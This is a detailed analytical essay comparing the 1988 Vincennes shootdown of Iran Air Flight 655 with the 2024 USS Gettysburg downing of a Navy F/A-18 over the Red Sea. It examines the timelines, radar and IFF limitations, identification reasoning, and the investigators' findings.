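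| Comparison | Civil departures | F-14 departures | Chance of an F-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole day, ten listings taken as ten flights | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Whole day, six flight numbers | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| One-hour window, patrols from all eight days | 1 | 3/8 | 27% |
| One-hour window, patrols from the last two days | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One-hour window, patrols from the previous Sunday and Tuesday | 1 | 0 | 0% |
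| One-hour window, no airliner expected | 0 | 3/8 | 100% |

The answer ranges from zero to certainty depending on which days are counted, though the arithmetic is correct in each case. On both 1 and 2 July an F-14 patrol began at 10:30, so a crew that remembered those mornings had some reason to expect a fighter at about that time. But 3 July was a Sunday, and on the two days in the previous week when Flight 655 was due, Sunday and Tuesday, the F-14s flew in the afternoon. That pattern may be chance, since two days are too few to establish that Iran kept its fighters away from the airliner's scheduled time.

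The estimate depends most on whether the crew still expected the airliner. Someone who assumed that the 9:50 flight had left on time would find no other civil departure until 12:40 and would conclude that the new contact was military. Someone who knew that the flight had not yet left would have put the chance of an F-14 at about a quarter. The 27-minute delay made a fighter seem more likely only if the crew wrongly ruled out the airliner.

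The table also leaves out Iran's other fighters. In the first half of June, F-4s and others flew 25 two-aircraft patrols from the area in 14 days, nearly two a day. If they were still flying at that rate on 3 July, fighters made up about a third of the day's departures rather than a seventh. Of the challenges issued to either airliners or Iranian military aircraft, 98 per cent went to the military aircraft. That figure overstates the chance that a new contact was military, because crews set aside the obvious airliners before issuing challenges.

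To account for new evidence, the starting odds that a contact is an F-14 are multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is with an F-14 than with an airliner. Suppose a report of a military transponder code, such as the false one on Vincennes, is four times as likely with an F-14, allowing for mistakes. Odds of 1 to 6 become 4 to 6, a 40 per cent chance of a fighter. A starting chance of 27 per cent, as in the table, rises to 60 per cent, and one of 50 per cent rises to 80. The factor of four is invented, but it shows how officers with different starting estimates could hear the same report and be left either doubtful or fairly sure.

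Even if the crew had been certain that the aircraft was an F-14, they could not have been certain that it would attack. The last confirmed attack on shipping by Iran's air force had been on 2 February, so none of the 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft in June was followed by one. If those cases were independent, the true rate of attack was very unlikely to be above 2.4 per cent. But most of those days were quiet, and on 3 July the ship was in a gun battle. During the fighting on 18 April, eleven F-4s had taken off from Bandar Abbas, and one kept closing on the cruiser USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings until the cruiser fired and damaged it. That was only one day, but it most resembled 3 July, and Rogers cited it among his reasons for firing.

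Working all this out would have taken longer than the few minutes available. The task force's staff could have done it beforehand, since the timetable and patrol times were on record, and sent each ship a short note listing what usually left Bandar Abbas and when.

### Firing at what nobody has seen

After the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times reported on a longstanding dispute over weapons that hit targets "beyond visual range", before anyone on the firing side has seen them. John Boyd, a retired Air Force weapons designer who had championed the F-16 fighter, asked about such shots, "is it really who we intended to shoot down?" Tom Amlie, an Air Force analyst, called the loss of the airliner further proof that the approach did not work.

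Amlie's evidence was mostly about missiles missing their targets. He said that before the Airbus, the Standard missile had hit only one aircraft in combat, in Vietnam. The newspaper added that in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war the longer-range Sparrow shot down seven aircraft and the short-range Sidewinder 200. Boyd's question is relevant to Flight 655, but these records and Denny Smith's complaint about the drone tests are not.

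Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the long-range weapons. Asked whether American forces would shoot down their own aircraft in a crowded European war, he conceded, "You can make a flat statement that that is going to happen." But he and others who shared his view dismissed equipping forces with simpler weapons as "no way to send the youth of our land into war". Both sides expected mistakes but disagreed about whether simpler weapons would lead to more deaths.

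For ships, Moorer's side had the stronger argument, because a captain who waited for lookouts to identify an aircraft by sight would often have waited too long. An aircraft can launch an Exocet before anyone aboard the target can see the aircraft. Visibility near Vincennes on 3 July was estimated at eight to ten miles, and Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13. The haze would have hindered an attacker as well, because a Maverick pilot has to keep the ship in view. But a cruiser is far easier to see than a fighter, and lookouts can spot an aircraft from much farther away than they can identify its type.

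Neither side mentioned that in Moorer's European example, unlike in the Gulf, the likely victims of a mistake were American or allied pilots, whom a better secure transponder could protect. The existing system, the Mark 12, dated from the 1950s and still used some vacuum tubes, and an Air Force official admitted that it did not always work. Its planned replacement, the Mark 15, was far behind schedule. Neither system would have helped an Iranian airliner. Josh Epstein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, called identification "one of those mundane necessities" that attract little attention or money.

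Smith predicted that the first time a long-range shot killed "some of our own guys", commanders would go back to checking targets by eye, as in Vietnam. They did not do so after the shootdown of Flight 655, which killed foreign civilians; Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

### Higher routes and a shared checklist

Fogarty asked the Navy to develop an "identification matrix" for sorting traffic in crowded skies during small wars, an agreed way of combining clues such as route, height, speed and code. It was to cover airliners on ordinary flights, military aircraft using them as cover, and airliners on suicide missions. Crowe wanted a more formal procedure for designating targets wherever airliners were flying. Both proposals would have made a crew state the basis for its identification before the captain had to act on it.

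According to *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), the organization's governing council called in July 1988 for better routes and better coordination between civil flights and military activity in the Gulf. In March 1989, the council attributed the loss of the airliner to "events and errors in identification" and urged states to ensure that civil aircraft were properly identified.

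Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. He proposed that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, then begin their descent over land on the other side. This would have been a small inconvenience for long-distance flights, but Flight 655 climbed at roughly 1,800 feet a minute and would have needed about 14 minutes to get that high, twice as long as it was in the air. On a route of only 123 miles, its pilots would have had to circle or fly inland before setting out for Dubai.

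## Flight 655 as a problem of time and distance

Flight 655 was in the air for a little over seven minutes, and the computers on Vincennes recorded almost all of the flight. Investigators matched the ship's tapes with radio recordings and testimony to build the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry report. In the table, times are Greenwich Mean Time, three and a half hours behind Bandar Abbas, and miles are nautical. The bearing is the direction from the ship to the aircraft, in degrees clockwise from north. Events listed without seconds happened at some point during the minute shown.

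| Time | Miles from Vincennes | Bearing | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 025 | 900 | SPY-1 first reports the aircraft, over the runway |
| 06:49 | 40 | 025 | 4,000 | First warning on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 | 025 | 6,160 | First warning on the civil distress frequency; an operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28–29 | 024 | 7,000 | Vincennes tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles |
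| 06:52 | 20 | 019–021 | About 10,000 | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 018 | 11,230 | USS Sides sends the last warning on the civil frequency |
| 06:54:05 | 11–12 | – | About 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 010 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 001 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The report gives two inconsistent totals. In his review, General Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire. The investigators' timeline puts impact only seven minutes and eight seconds after detection, although 38 seconds passed between the turn of the firing key and impact. One total is off by about half a minute, which is too little to matter here.

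Rogers himself had less time. According to Fogarty, about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between the captain first learning of a possible threat and making his decision. He would therefore have learned of it at about 06:50:25, around the time word of an F-14 was spreading through the combat information centre. He spent most of those minutes dealing with the Iranian boats. One of the ship's two guns jammed at 06:50, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* describes the cruiser heeling at 32 degrees, with men struggling to stand and the lights flickering. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide about the aircraft.

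At 06:51 the officer coordinating air defence told headquarters in Bahrain that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Rear Admiral Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He could not check what the aircraft was, because his flagship's data link was out of order and the airline timetable was in the operations office, not in the room where he and his staff were following the fight.

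The aircraft passed the 20-mile mark at about 06:52:45, judging by its recorded speed. The air-defence officer asked to fire, but Rogers held off because nobody had detected a fighter's radar emissions. He waited about 80 seconds more. Crowe thought Rogers could not safely have let the aircraft come much closer than ten miles, since he needed room for a second shot and wanted to stay out of reach of a Maverick missile. The aircraft took about 95 seconds to fly from 20 miles out to ten, so Rogers used most of the time available, which Fogarty counted in his favour.

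The shot took 38 seconds, 17 of them between Rogers turning the key and the launch. One operator had pressed the button requesting a fire-control radar more than 20 times since 06:52, but the computer had rejected every request because the ship's air-warfare coordinator had not finished authorising it. The coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons and did not find the right one until three seconds after Rogers turned the key. As a result, Vincennes never lit up the aircraft with fire-control radar as a warning, although the coordinator had asked for and received permission to do so at 20 miles. The airliner could not have detected the beam anyway.

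### Ample time to shoot

Even with this fumbling, the crew had more time than they would have had in the battle Aegis was designed for. A missile first detected 47 miles away would arrive in about 77 to 147 seconds at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, the speed range in the ship's doctrine statement for very high and fast tracks.

The last column of the next table estimates how long a captain could take to decide. It assumes that the ship must hit the target eight miles out and that the shot takes 38 seconds, as on 3 July. The time left, in seconds, is

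(47 − 8) ÷ speed in knots × 3,600 − 38.

| Contact first detected 47 miles away | Speed (knots) | Seconds to reach the ship | Seconds left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 2,200 | 77 | 26 |
| Slower missile | 1,150 | 147 | 84 |
| Aircraft at the airliner's final speed | 383 | 442 | 329 |

The real crew had about 425 seconds, longer than the time in the last row, because the airliner was still gaining speed. A very high missile would also take longer to reach than the airliner did, which would reduce the first two figures further. A crew that could handle either missile had several times as long as it needed to shoot down Flight 655.

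The extra minutes were for identifying the aircraft, a step that a missile's speed makes largely unnecessary. They could help only if the crew learned something new, and the crew of Vincennes learned little. The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable when the track appeared. Cox writes that a sailor who checked the schedule reported no flight, which Cox blames on the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. After that, the crew mostly repeated warnings and got no answer.

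The crew heard the correct identification once, at about 06:51, when an officer behind Rogers called out that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. David Evans, in his 1993 case study for the U.S. Naval Institute, names the officer as Lieutenant William Montford. Crowe noted that nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

The aircraft's course also became more informative as it approached. Rogers counted among his reasons that its bearing stayed constant while the range fell, which is the sign of a collision course. The tapes support this only for the first four minutes or so. The distance at which an aircraft will pass a ship is

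range × sin(angle between its course and the direct line to the ship).

At 34 miles the airliner was on a course of 206 degrees and the bearing to Vincennes was 205, so it was heading to pass about 0.6 miles from the ship. By 20 miles its course had changed to 210 and the bearing to the ship was about 200, which puts the closest approach at 3.5 miles. The same calculation at ten miles gives 3.6. These estimates use rounded bearings and ignore the ship's own turns, but by the last two, Flight 655 was going to pass three or four miles to the west. Rogers had earlier placed USS Elmer Montgomery about four miles off his port quarter, which may be why one officer thought the aircraft had veered towards the frigate.

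A fighter with missiles could have attacked from that course, so the change in bearing did not prove the aircraft harmless. A suicide pilot, though, would have had to turn back towards the ship. Most of the change came in the last two minutes, when Rogers had the least attention to spare. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci does not seem to have taken it into account when he presented the findings in August. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes him describing "one target moving steadily at you on a constant bearing" and a "sense of inexorability".

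### An airfield inside radar range

Peace Magazine's *The Instructive Tragedy of the Airbus* gives the range of the Aegis radar as 200 miles. An aircraft flying at the airliner's final speed of 383 knots would cover that distance in about 31 minutes. The article also says the system showed the Airbus descending, which the tapes disprove.

Vincennes could not have had that much notice of Flight 655, which first had to rise above the radar's horizon. For a radar 50 feet above the water, the greatest distance at which it can detect an aircraft, in nautical miles, is roughly

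1.23 × (√50 + √aircraft's height in feet).

For an aircraft at 900 feet, the radar horizon is 46 miles away. The SPY-1 detected the Airbus at 47 miles, about as far as the curve of the earth allowed, with some help from ducting that morning. At its average rate of climb, the airliner would have taken about half a minute to reach 900 feet, so a perfect radar could have given the crew at most that much more time.

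By the same formula, an aircraft 200 miles away has to be at an altitude of at least about 24,000 feet for the ship's radar to detect it. At 14,000 feet, the altitude controllers had assigned to Flight 655, the radar can detect an aircraft 154 miles away, which gives the ship about 24 minutes of warning.

Crowe was describing this loss of warning when he wrote that the problem was "not the fault of the system but geography". He listed long-range radar among the main advantages of Aegis, since it gives operators "additional time to react, to gather data, and to make considered judgments". But the radar gives them that time only if the aircraft starts far away. In mid-ocean, nothing takes off within 200 miles of a ship except from another ship, but Flight 655 took off 47 miles from the Vincennes.

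The Americans had seven minutes, which in practice was too short for slower and more conclusive methods of identifying the aircraft. With half an hour, the pilot of the F-14 that Forrestal launched at 06:47 might well have reached the airliner and looked at it. Someone on Less's staff could also have fetched the timetable from the operations office and asked a controller ashore whether the 9:50 flight had left late.

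Of the other advantages Crowe listed, fast reaction and the ability to track many targets still worked close to shore, but a single airliner put no strain on either. Both help a crew shoot, but the ship had lost the advantage that helps a crew identify its target. Geography is therefore a fair defence of the radar but a weaker defence of the Navy, which knew where the airfield was when it sent the ship.

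### What Sides made of the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, provides a rough test of how far these conditions explain the mistake. Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes. Its radar detected the airliner at about 06:48, at a range of 32 miles and a height of 1,500 feet, so its crew had roughly a minute less than the crew of Vincennes. They also heard from Vincennes that the aircraft was an F-14.

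Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, checked that his crew had tried to radio Flight 655, then had them lock a fire-control radar on to it. In his experience, Iranian military aircraft turned back when that happened, but this one flew on. According to Fogarty, Carlson judged it no threat based on how far from the Sides it would pass, what an F-14 could do against ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. He told Evans that it was also climbing, slow, and flying through the middle of his missiles' range.

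Carlson did not work out what the aircraft was. Cox writes that he took it for an airliner, but neither Fogarty's finding nor Carlson's account to Evans supports this. Carlson considered that it might be an F-14 and still saw no reason to fear it, which counts against Crowe's argument that Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified contact as he would a fighter.

Some of the disagreement was about whether Iran's F-14s could attack ships. Fogarty writes in his opinions that they could, using Maverick missiles, bombs or modified rockets. Cox writes that American intelligence had no evidence that Iran had fitted them with air-to-surface missiles and only judged it possible. If Cox is right, Carlson's estimate of the danger was better.

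Two men on Sides identified the airliner from a transponder code beginning with 67, recognising it as the regular service from Bandar Abbas that American crews called the "Haj" flight. They recalled telling the officer who was running the ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it. Fogarty's timeline puts this at about 06:51. In Evans's version, the specialists worked it out at almost the moment Vincennes fired. In either case, Carlson learned of it too late, so a ship without Aegis and outside the gun battle also failed to get the correct identification to its captain in time.

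Sides also sent the clearest warning of the morning, about 40 seconds before the launch and at a range of 15.5 miles. It gave the aircraft's position relative to Vincennes and an approximate transponder code, which a pilot could compare with his own. According to the Navy's report to ICAO, cited by Evans, this was the only message the pilot could not have mistaken as meant for someone else.

Carlson had an easier decision than Rogers. The aircraft was flying across his front and towards the cruiser. His crew was not fighting boats, and he did not know that Rogers might be hearing reports of a dive. If Carlson was wrong, another ship would probably be hit. Sides also had a data link that gave Carlson much the same picture that Rogers had. USS Elmer Montgomery, a frigate only about five miles from Vincennes, lacked the link and never had the airliner on radar.

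Even so, a crew with an older radar and less time had enough information to judge the aircraft correctly. Being close to the airfield made the mistake easier to make, but not unavoidable. Carlson agreed, telling the investigators that people had enough information to prevent the shootdown if they had processed it properly, and he included himself in the criticism. The Los Angeles Times quoted his admission that he "did not think to push for a reevaluation" of the aircraft's IFF.

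### A working system and a wrong decision

Fogarty's verdict that Aegis functioned as designed met suspicion even before the Pentagon released it. Time reported speculation in Washington that someone had leaked the finding of human error to protect the system. A congressional aide told the magazine, "If Aegis doesn't work, the carrier groups can't survive." The Navy had a motive to protect Aegis, but the crew of Sides and intelligence sources also supported the data on the cruiser's tapes, so the verdict does not depend on the tapes alone.

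Accurate data might not have stopped Rogers, although Fogarty suggested it could have. Fogarty listed 16 considerations on which Rogers had mainly based his decision, and the data undercut only the military transponder code, the descent, and probably the supposed manoeuvre into an attack position.

More than half of the remaining reasons concerned the place and the date, and would have applied to almost any aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas that morning. They included the shared airfield, the warnings about the holiday weekend, the Iranian patrol plane to the west and the memory of USS Stark. Without the false reports, the evidence against this particular aircraft was its course, its height and position in the airway, its lack of radar emissions and its silence on the radio. Crowe considered that enough to justify firing, but Carlson, who had much the same facts though he was not the one under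 threat, did not.

At 06:51, after the false F-14 report, Vincennes announced the plan to fire. Crowe estimated that Rogers heard the aircraft was descending only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to shoot. The report of a descent therefore came too late to explain the plan, but it may have led him to stop waiting.

The false F-14 report arose partly because the ship was close enough to the coastal airfield for a military aircraft parked there to answer its IFF query. The report also depended on an operator's mistake and on colleagues trusting a reply that appeared only briefly.

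The wrong altitude calls had less to do with where the ship was. Fogarty thought that a petty officer who was convinced he was tracking a fighter had unconsciously distorted the data, or had confused the falling range with altitude. Rogers blamed a reassigned track number. The ship's computers had first called the airliner 4474, then switched to the number Sides was using, and 4474 passed to an American aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who still asked about 4474 could have received an accurate report that the American aircraft was descending. Cox accepts this explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares the ship's data with what witnesses remembered. It also supports Rogers's explanation, and concludes that stress mattered less than Fogarty believed. Evans objects that Rogers announced his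 intention to fire before the number reappeared on his screens, so the mix-up cannot have prompted that announcement. The mix-up could still have produced the later altitude calls, and ships sharing tracks could make the same error in mid-ocean.

The large screens would not have helped with the altitude either, but the air-defence officer had it on a readout directly in front of him and did not check. He testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

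### Half an hour at high speed

Evans thought the official accounts began too late. They focused on the last five minutes, he wrote, and none of the senior officers discussed the decisions that had created the time pressure. Rogers had been heading for the boats at top speed for half an hour before he opened fire.

At 30 knots a ship covers 15 miles in half an hour. If Vincennes had stayed put, and if its dash was more or less straight towards the airfield, the airliner would have needed about two minutes and 20 seconds more to reach it (15 ÷ 383 hours). The crew would have had a third more time, though still far less than half an hour. Their attention would have improved by more than that, because the captain and his staff would not have been in a gun battle. Crowe argued that the machine could not alter distance, but a captain can do so by choosing where to take the ship.

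Rogers told Evans that after the boats fired at his helicopter, he went north to bring it back under the protection of his missiles. Evans replied that the helicopter was already within the missiles' range and could fly away three times as fast as the ship could approach. The pilot conceded to the investigators that he had gone within two or three miles of the boats, although his orders were to stay at least four miles away.

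Evans's strongest evidence concerns a three-minute period before the airliner took off. At 06:39 Rogers reported that the boats were closing on his ships and asked for permission to fire, which he got at 06:41. Crowe testified to Congress in 1992 that the boats turned towards Vincennes at 06:42 and that the cruiser opened fire a minute later. If the boats did turn at 06:42, Rogers had asked to shoot at them before they turned to attack. Navy video from the bridge shows the crew of one Iranian boat relaxing on deck as the cruiser passed. Rogers denied having looked for a fight: "We weren't leaning on our toes trying to create a problem."

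Evans also accused officials of protecting a false story. Eleven days after the shootdown, Vice President George Bush told the United Nations that Vincennes had acted in self-defence while helping a neutral ship under attack. Fogarty's report left out when the boats turned and did not question whether Rogers should have pursued them in an air-defence cruiser. The Navy later decorated Rogers. Evans surmised that a presidential election four months away had discouraged full disclosure, but he had no direct evidence. He also relied heavily on Carlson, who had his own part in the events to explain. But the sequence of times comes from Fogarty's report and from Crowe, who supplied the missing minute while defending Rogers.

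## Aegis near coasts since 1988, and USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Fogarty ended his inquiry with 13 recommendations. General Crist rejected three on 5 August 1988, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the others two weeks later. His approval only passed them on for action. The last column of the table lists what U.S. Department of Defense papers from that summer record as already done, which is much less than Carlucci approved.

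| Fogarty's recommendation | Decision in August 1988 | Already done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Begin radio warnings with the aircraft's transponder code and its position from a landmark | Rejected | The task force had rewritten its warnings in its own way |
| Tell Iran that aircraft crossing the Gulf below 25,000 feet would be suspect | Rejected | Officials were pursuing parts of this through ICAO |
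| Brief arriving ships more fully on airliners and keep working with air traffic controllers | Approved | The task force had sent out an update on airline flights on 13 July |
| Consider showing altitude on the large screens | Approved; Crowe also wanted "ascending" or "descending" shown | Nothing recorded |
| Find a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft | Approved | Nothing recorded |
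| Study how stress affects the crews of such ships | Approved; Crist wanted stress included in battle simulations | Nothing recorded |
| Agree on a fleet-wide method of sorting airliners from attackers, and train with it | Approved | Nothing recorded |

The radio warnings to aircraft changed fastest. Fogarty wanted them to include the aircraft's transponder code, as USS Sides's last call to Flight 655 had. Crist replied that the task force's new wording was adequate. Fogarty had also described the ships' shortage of VHF radios as a handicap, but he did not recommend adding any.

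He called visual identification "the only positive means" of telling a friendly or commercial aircraft from a hostile one, but conceded that the United States had too few aircraft to provide it continuously over the Gulf. His substitute was the message to Iran, which would have made airliners responsible for showing they were not hostile, including those on routes too short to reach 25,000 feet.

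Third, Crist rejected Fogarty's recommendation that no one be disciplined. Censors removed the paragraph containing his reasons. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew despite his objection.

### Detecting more things near land

In the 1990s the Navy shifted its focus from the open ocean to operations near hostile coasts. For its later destroyers it developed a version of the Aegis radar, the SPY-1D(V), to cope with clutter, or unwanted echoes, near land. A hillside returns a far stronger echo than a small missile flying in front of it. Radars can separate the two because a moving object shifts the frequency of its echo, but waves, rain and traffic on a coastal road also move, so their echoes shift too.

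The air near coasts also makes it harder to track missiles. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* reproduces measurements from 20 live firings near coasts. The distance at which a SPY-1 radar obtained a firm track varied by a factor of three to four. A missile covering nine nautical miles a minute would give the crew a little over two minutes if the radar had a firm track at 20 miles, but only about 33 seconds at five miles.

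The Applied Physics Laboratory had developed a way to predict these effects, using small weather rockets and helicopters with sensors. Crews had tried it on several deployments by 2001 and liked it, but Filipoff found almost none of this equipment in the fleet years later. After missile attacks on American ships in the Red Sea in October 2016, the Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics said the first lesson was how the coastal environment had affected the ships' combat systems. Until then, the Navy's best data had come from simulations and from firings off Virginia and southern California, where conditions were easier.

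A radar that rejects clutter better helps somewhat with identification. It can start a track sooner, which gives the crew more time, and a steadier track gives a more reliable course, speed and height. Bending of the radar beam can make an aircraft appear to change direction, so removing such errors removes false clues. But the radar on Vincennes had followed Flight 655 almost from the runway and measured its climb correctly. Better clutter rejection would not have shown the crew who was flying it. Near a busy coast, a more sensitive radar also gives operators more contacts to identify.

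Crews also need to know how well their own equipment is working. Filipoff describes how Jim Kilby, as captain of an Aegis cruiser, set his own numerical target for the condition of its SPY-1 radar because the Navy had given him no useful one. "You can't manage what you can't measure," Kilby wrote. He was the Navy's second most senior officer by the time it published its investigation of USS Gettysburg.

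### Two missiles at friendly jets

In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, commanded air defence for the group around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. On the night of 21 December Greenwich time (22 December in the Red Sea), Gettysburg shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets and fired at another. A year later the Navy released a heavily censored 152-page report. The fullest accounts of the report are The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

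The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. The Houthis answered sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Captain Justin Hodges, the commander of Gettysburg, who called his superiors to voice concern. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air.

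Later that evening the jets returned to the carrier. The watch on Gettysburg believed all of them had already landed. At 11:25 p.m. the cruiser fired an SM-2 at a Super Hornet serving as a tanker. The jet's two crew members had been watching the cruiser and thought it was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected before it hit.

About a minute later Gettysburg fired at a second jet, which had recently refuelled from the first. The pilot lit his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him and exploded in the water. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

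By then a lawyer on the carrier group's staff had noticed friendly markings on what the ships had called a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the staff's watch still took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. Others called for one but were ignored or not heard. The delay could not have caused the first shot, and only an order within about a minute could have prevented the second, but the delay left the other returning jets at risk.

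### How the ship lost track of its own side

Early reports described the mistake as hard to understand. Fortune (2024) pointed out that a group's ships stay linked by radar and radio, but the investigation found that these links had been failing for weeks.

A returning Super Hornet identifies itself as friendly mainly by answering encrypted IFF queries with its transponder and by broadcasting its position and identity to the rest of the force over Link 16. Both methods were unreliable on Gettysburg. The IFF display sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in Mode 5 (the current encrypted mode), or failed to match replies with tracks from the network that ships use to share radar data. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly and was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9.

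The cruiser had also reduced its SPY-1 radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before it fired. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead, the successor to the E-2C, had radar trouble too.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch in the combat information centre had changed while the jets were returning, and that nobody had told the new operators the IFF was faulty. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

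An example with invented numbers shows why this ignorance mattered so much. Suppose a working IFF system displays a reply from 19 friendly jets in 20, and never from a missile. A missile is then 20 times as likely as a friendly jet to show no reply. If the odds that a contact is a missile start at 1 to 10, the lack of a reply raises them to 2 to 1. But if the system is broken and displays no replies, the lack of one is equally likely for either, and the odds should stay at 1 to 10. Two operators could therefore look at the same screen and reach opposite conclusions, both reasoning correctly from what they believed about the equipment.

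Unlike Aegis in Fogarty's account, Gettysburg's IFF did not function as designed. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board" and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. The Navy has spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting weaknesses in Aegis, much of it apparently on software.

### Seven days out of 45

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. It arrived in the Red Sea on 18 December. Air Force Times writes that Truman had arrived ten days before the shootdown, but also that the cruiser arrived four days after the carrier. The second statement puts Truman's arrival on 14 December, a week before the shootdown, which agrees with The War Zone.

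USS Gettysburg, which was supposed to coordinate air defence, took no part in planning the strike on Yemen. The carrier's aviators had prepared a briefing on air defence, but the air defence commander had not fully approved it and not every unit received it. One official in the strike group complained that its last joint exercise at sea had lasted two days, which was too short to try something, find that it failed and try another way.

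In its summary of the investigation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and persist, when they think the captain is about to make a mistake. It was also lacking on 3 July 1988, when the officer who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner did so only once.

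### What the captain should have known

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him recover it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that they faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and trusting the ship's technology too much. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had also failed, by not assessing how much risk had built up in the group from worn equipment and limited practice.

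By contrast, Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently, and Crowe saw no other responsible course. The two cases differed in their facts, but also in the standard applied. Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time". The 2025 report judged Hodges against "the totality of information available" to him, including information that he and his team overlooked. Rogers would have been judged much more harshly by that standard, since a readout beside him showed the Airbus climbing. The harsher verdict on Hodges is therefore weak evidence that he made the worse decision.

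Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times and The War Zone report that the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times reports that his standard two-year tour had ended, so his departure may not have been a punishment. Officials told the Washington Examiner (*Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*) that they had taken action against all the operators involved, ranging from loss of a watch qualification to procedures under military law. They would not publish the details.

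### Vincennes and Gettysburg compared

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent attacks | A gun battle with boats was under way; Iranian fighters had threatened American ships in April | The Houthis had fired missiles and drones at the group that night |
| Aircraft near the ship | Airliners and Iranian military aircraft | The carrier's own aircraft, with Houthi drones and missiles |
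| Time available | Seven minutes from take-off; the captain had under four | The group knew of the jets before they took off; a real missile might have left under two minutes |
| Clues that the contact was harmless | A civil transponder code and a steady climb | Encrypted IFF, Link 16 reports and the carrier's own flight schedule |
| State of the equipment | Radar and IFF worked; an operator left the IFF query pointing at the airfield | IFF and Link 16 were faulty; radar coverage had been reduced |
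| Training with the carrier group | Four days in May | Seven days together out of the previous 45 |
| Nearest carrier | Outside the Gulf, with no fighters near the strait | Close enough for the jets to be landing on it |

The most important difference is that the Super Hornets were friendly aircraft carrying military IFF. This gave them a reliable way to identify themselves, which an airliner lacks, but the cruiser could not use it properly.

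The Vincennes crew also had less time. Flight 655 was a new contact, and they had only the minutes after its take-off to identify it. In the Red Sea, American commanders had launched the Super Hornets themselves and had hours to keep track of them. Gettysburg's crew ran short of time only after mistaking them for missiles. Once a crew believes a missile is less than two minutes away, checking seems more dangerous than firing.

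Both crews had also ruled out the correct explanation before they fired. On Vincennes, a sailor checked the timetable and found no matching flight, because the airliner was late. On Gettysburg, the watch believed that every friendly jet had landed. If no friendly aircraft can be in the air, an unknown contact has to be something else, and the other evidence hardly matters. The watch on Gettysburg could, in principle, have checked its belief by asking the carrier how many aircraft still had to land.

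In most respects, Gettysburg was much closer than Vincennes to the battle the Navy had designed Aegis for. It was defending a carrier against incoming missiles, with friendly fighters and a radar aircraft overhead. It was also close to a hostile coast, which shortened the warning, but the jets it fired at had not come from an enemy airfield a few minutes away. Its crew still misidentified an aircraft, then did so again within a minute. A nearby carrier would therefore not have guaranteed the safety of Flight 655. A fighter pilot beside the Airbus could have recognised it, but his report would have had to reach Rogers, and Rogers would have had to believe it.

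After the shootdown, the tactics centre that had studied the 2016 attacks led 15 changes to combat training. The Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to apply lessons from such accidents to training. Some of the strain remains. A senior official told Breaking Defense that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled.

### The attackers they did stop

Aegis ships also made many correct decisions in the Red Sea. According to the investigation, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The ships often had seconds to respond while operating among merchant vessels and friendly aircraft. Gettysburg's two shots are the only known case in that campaign of an Aegis ship firing at American jets.

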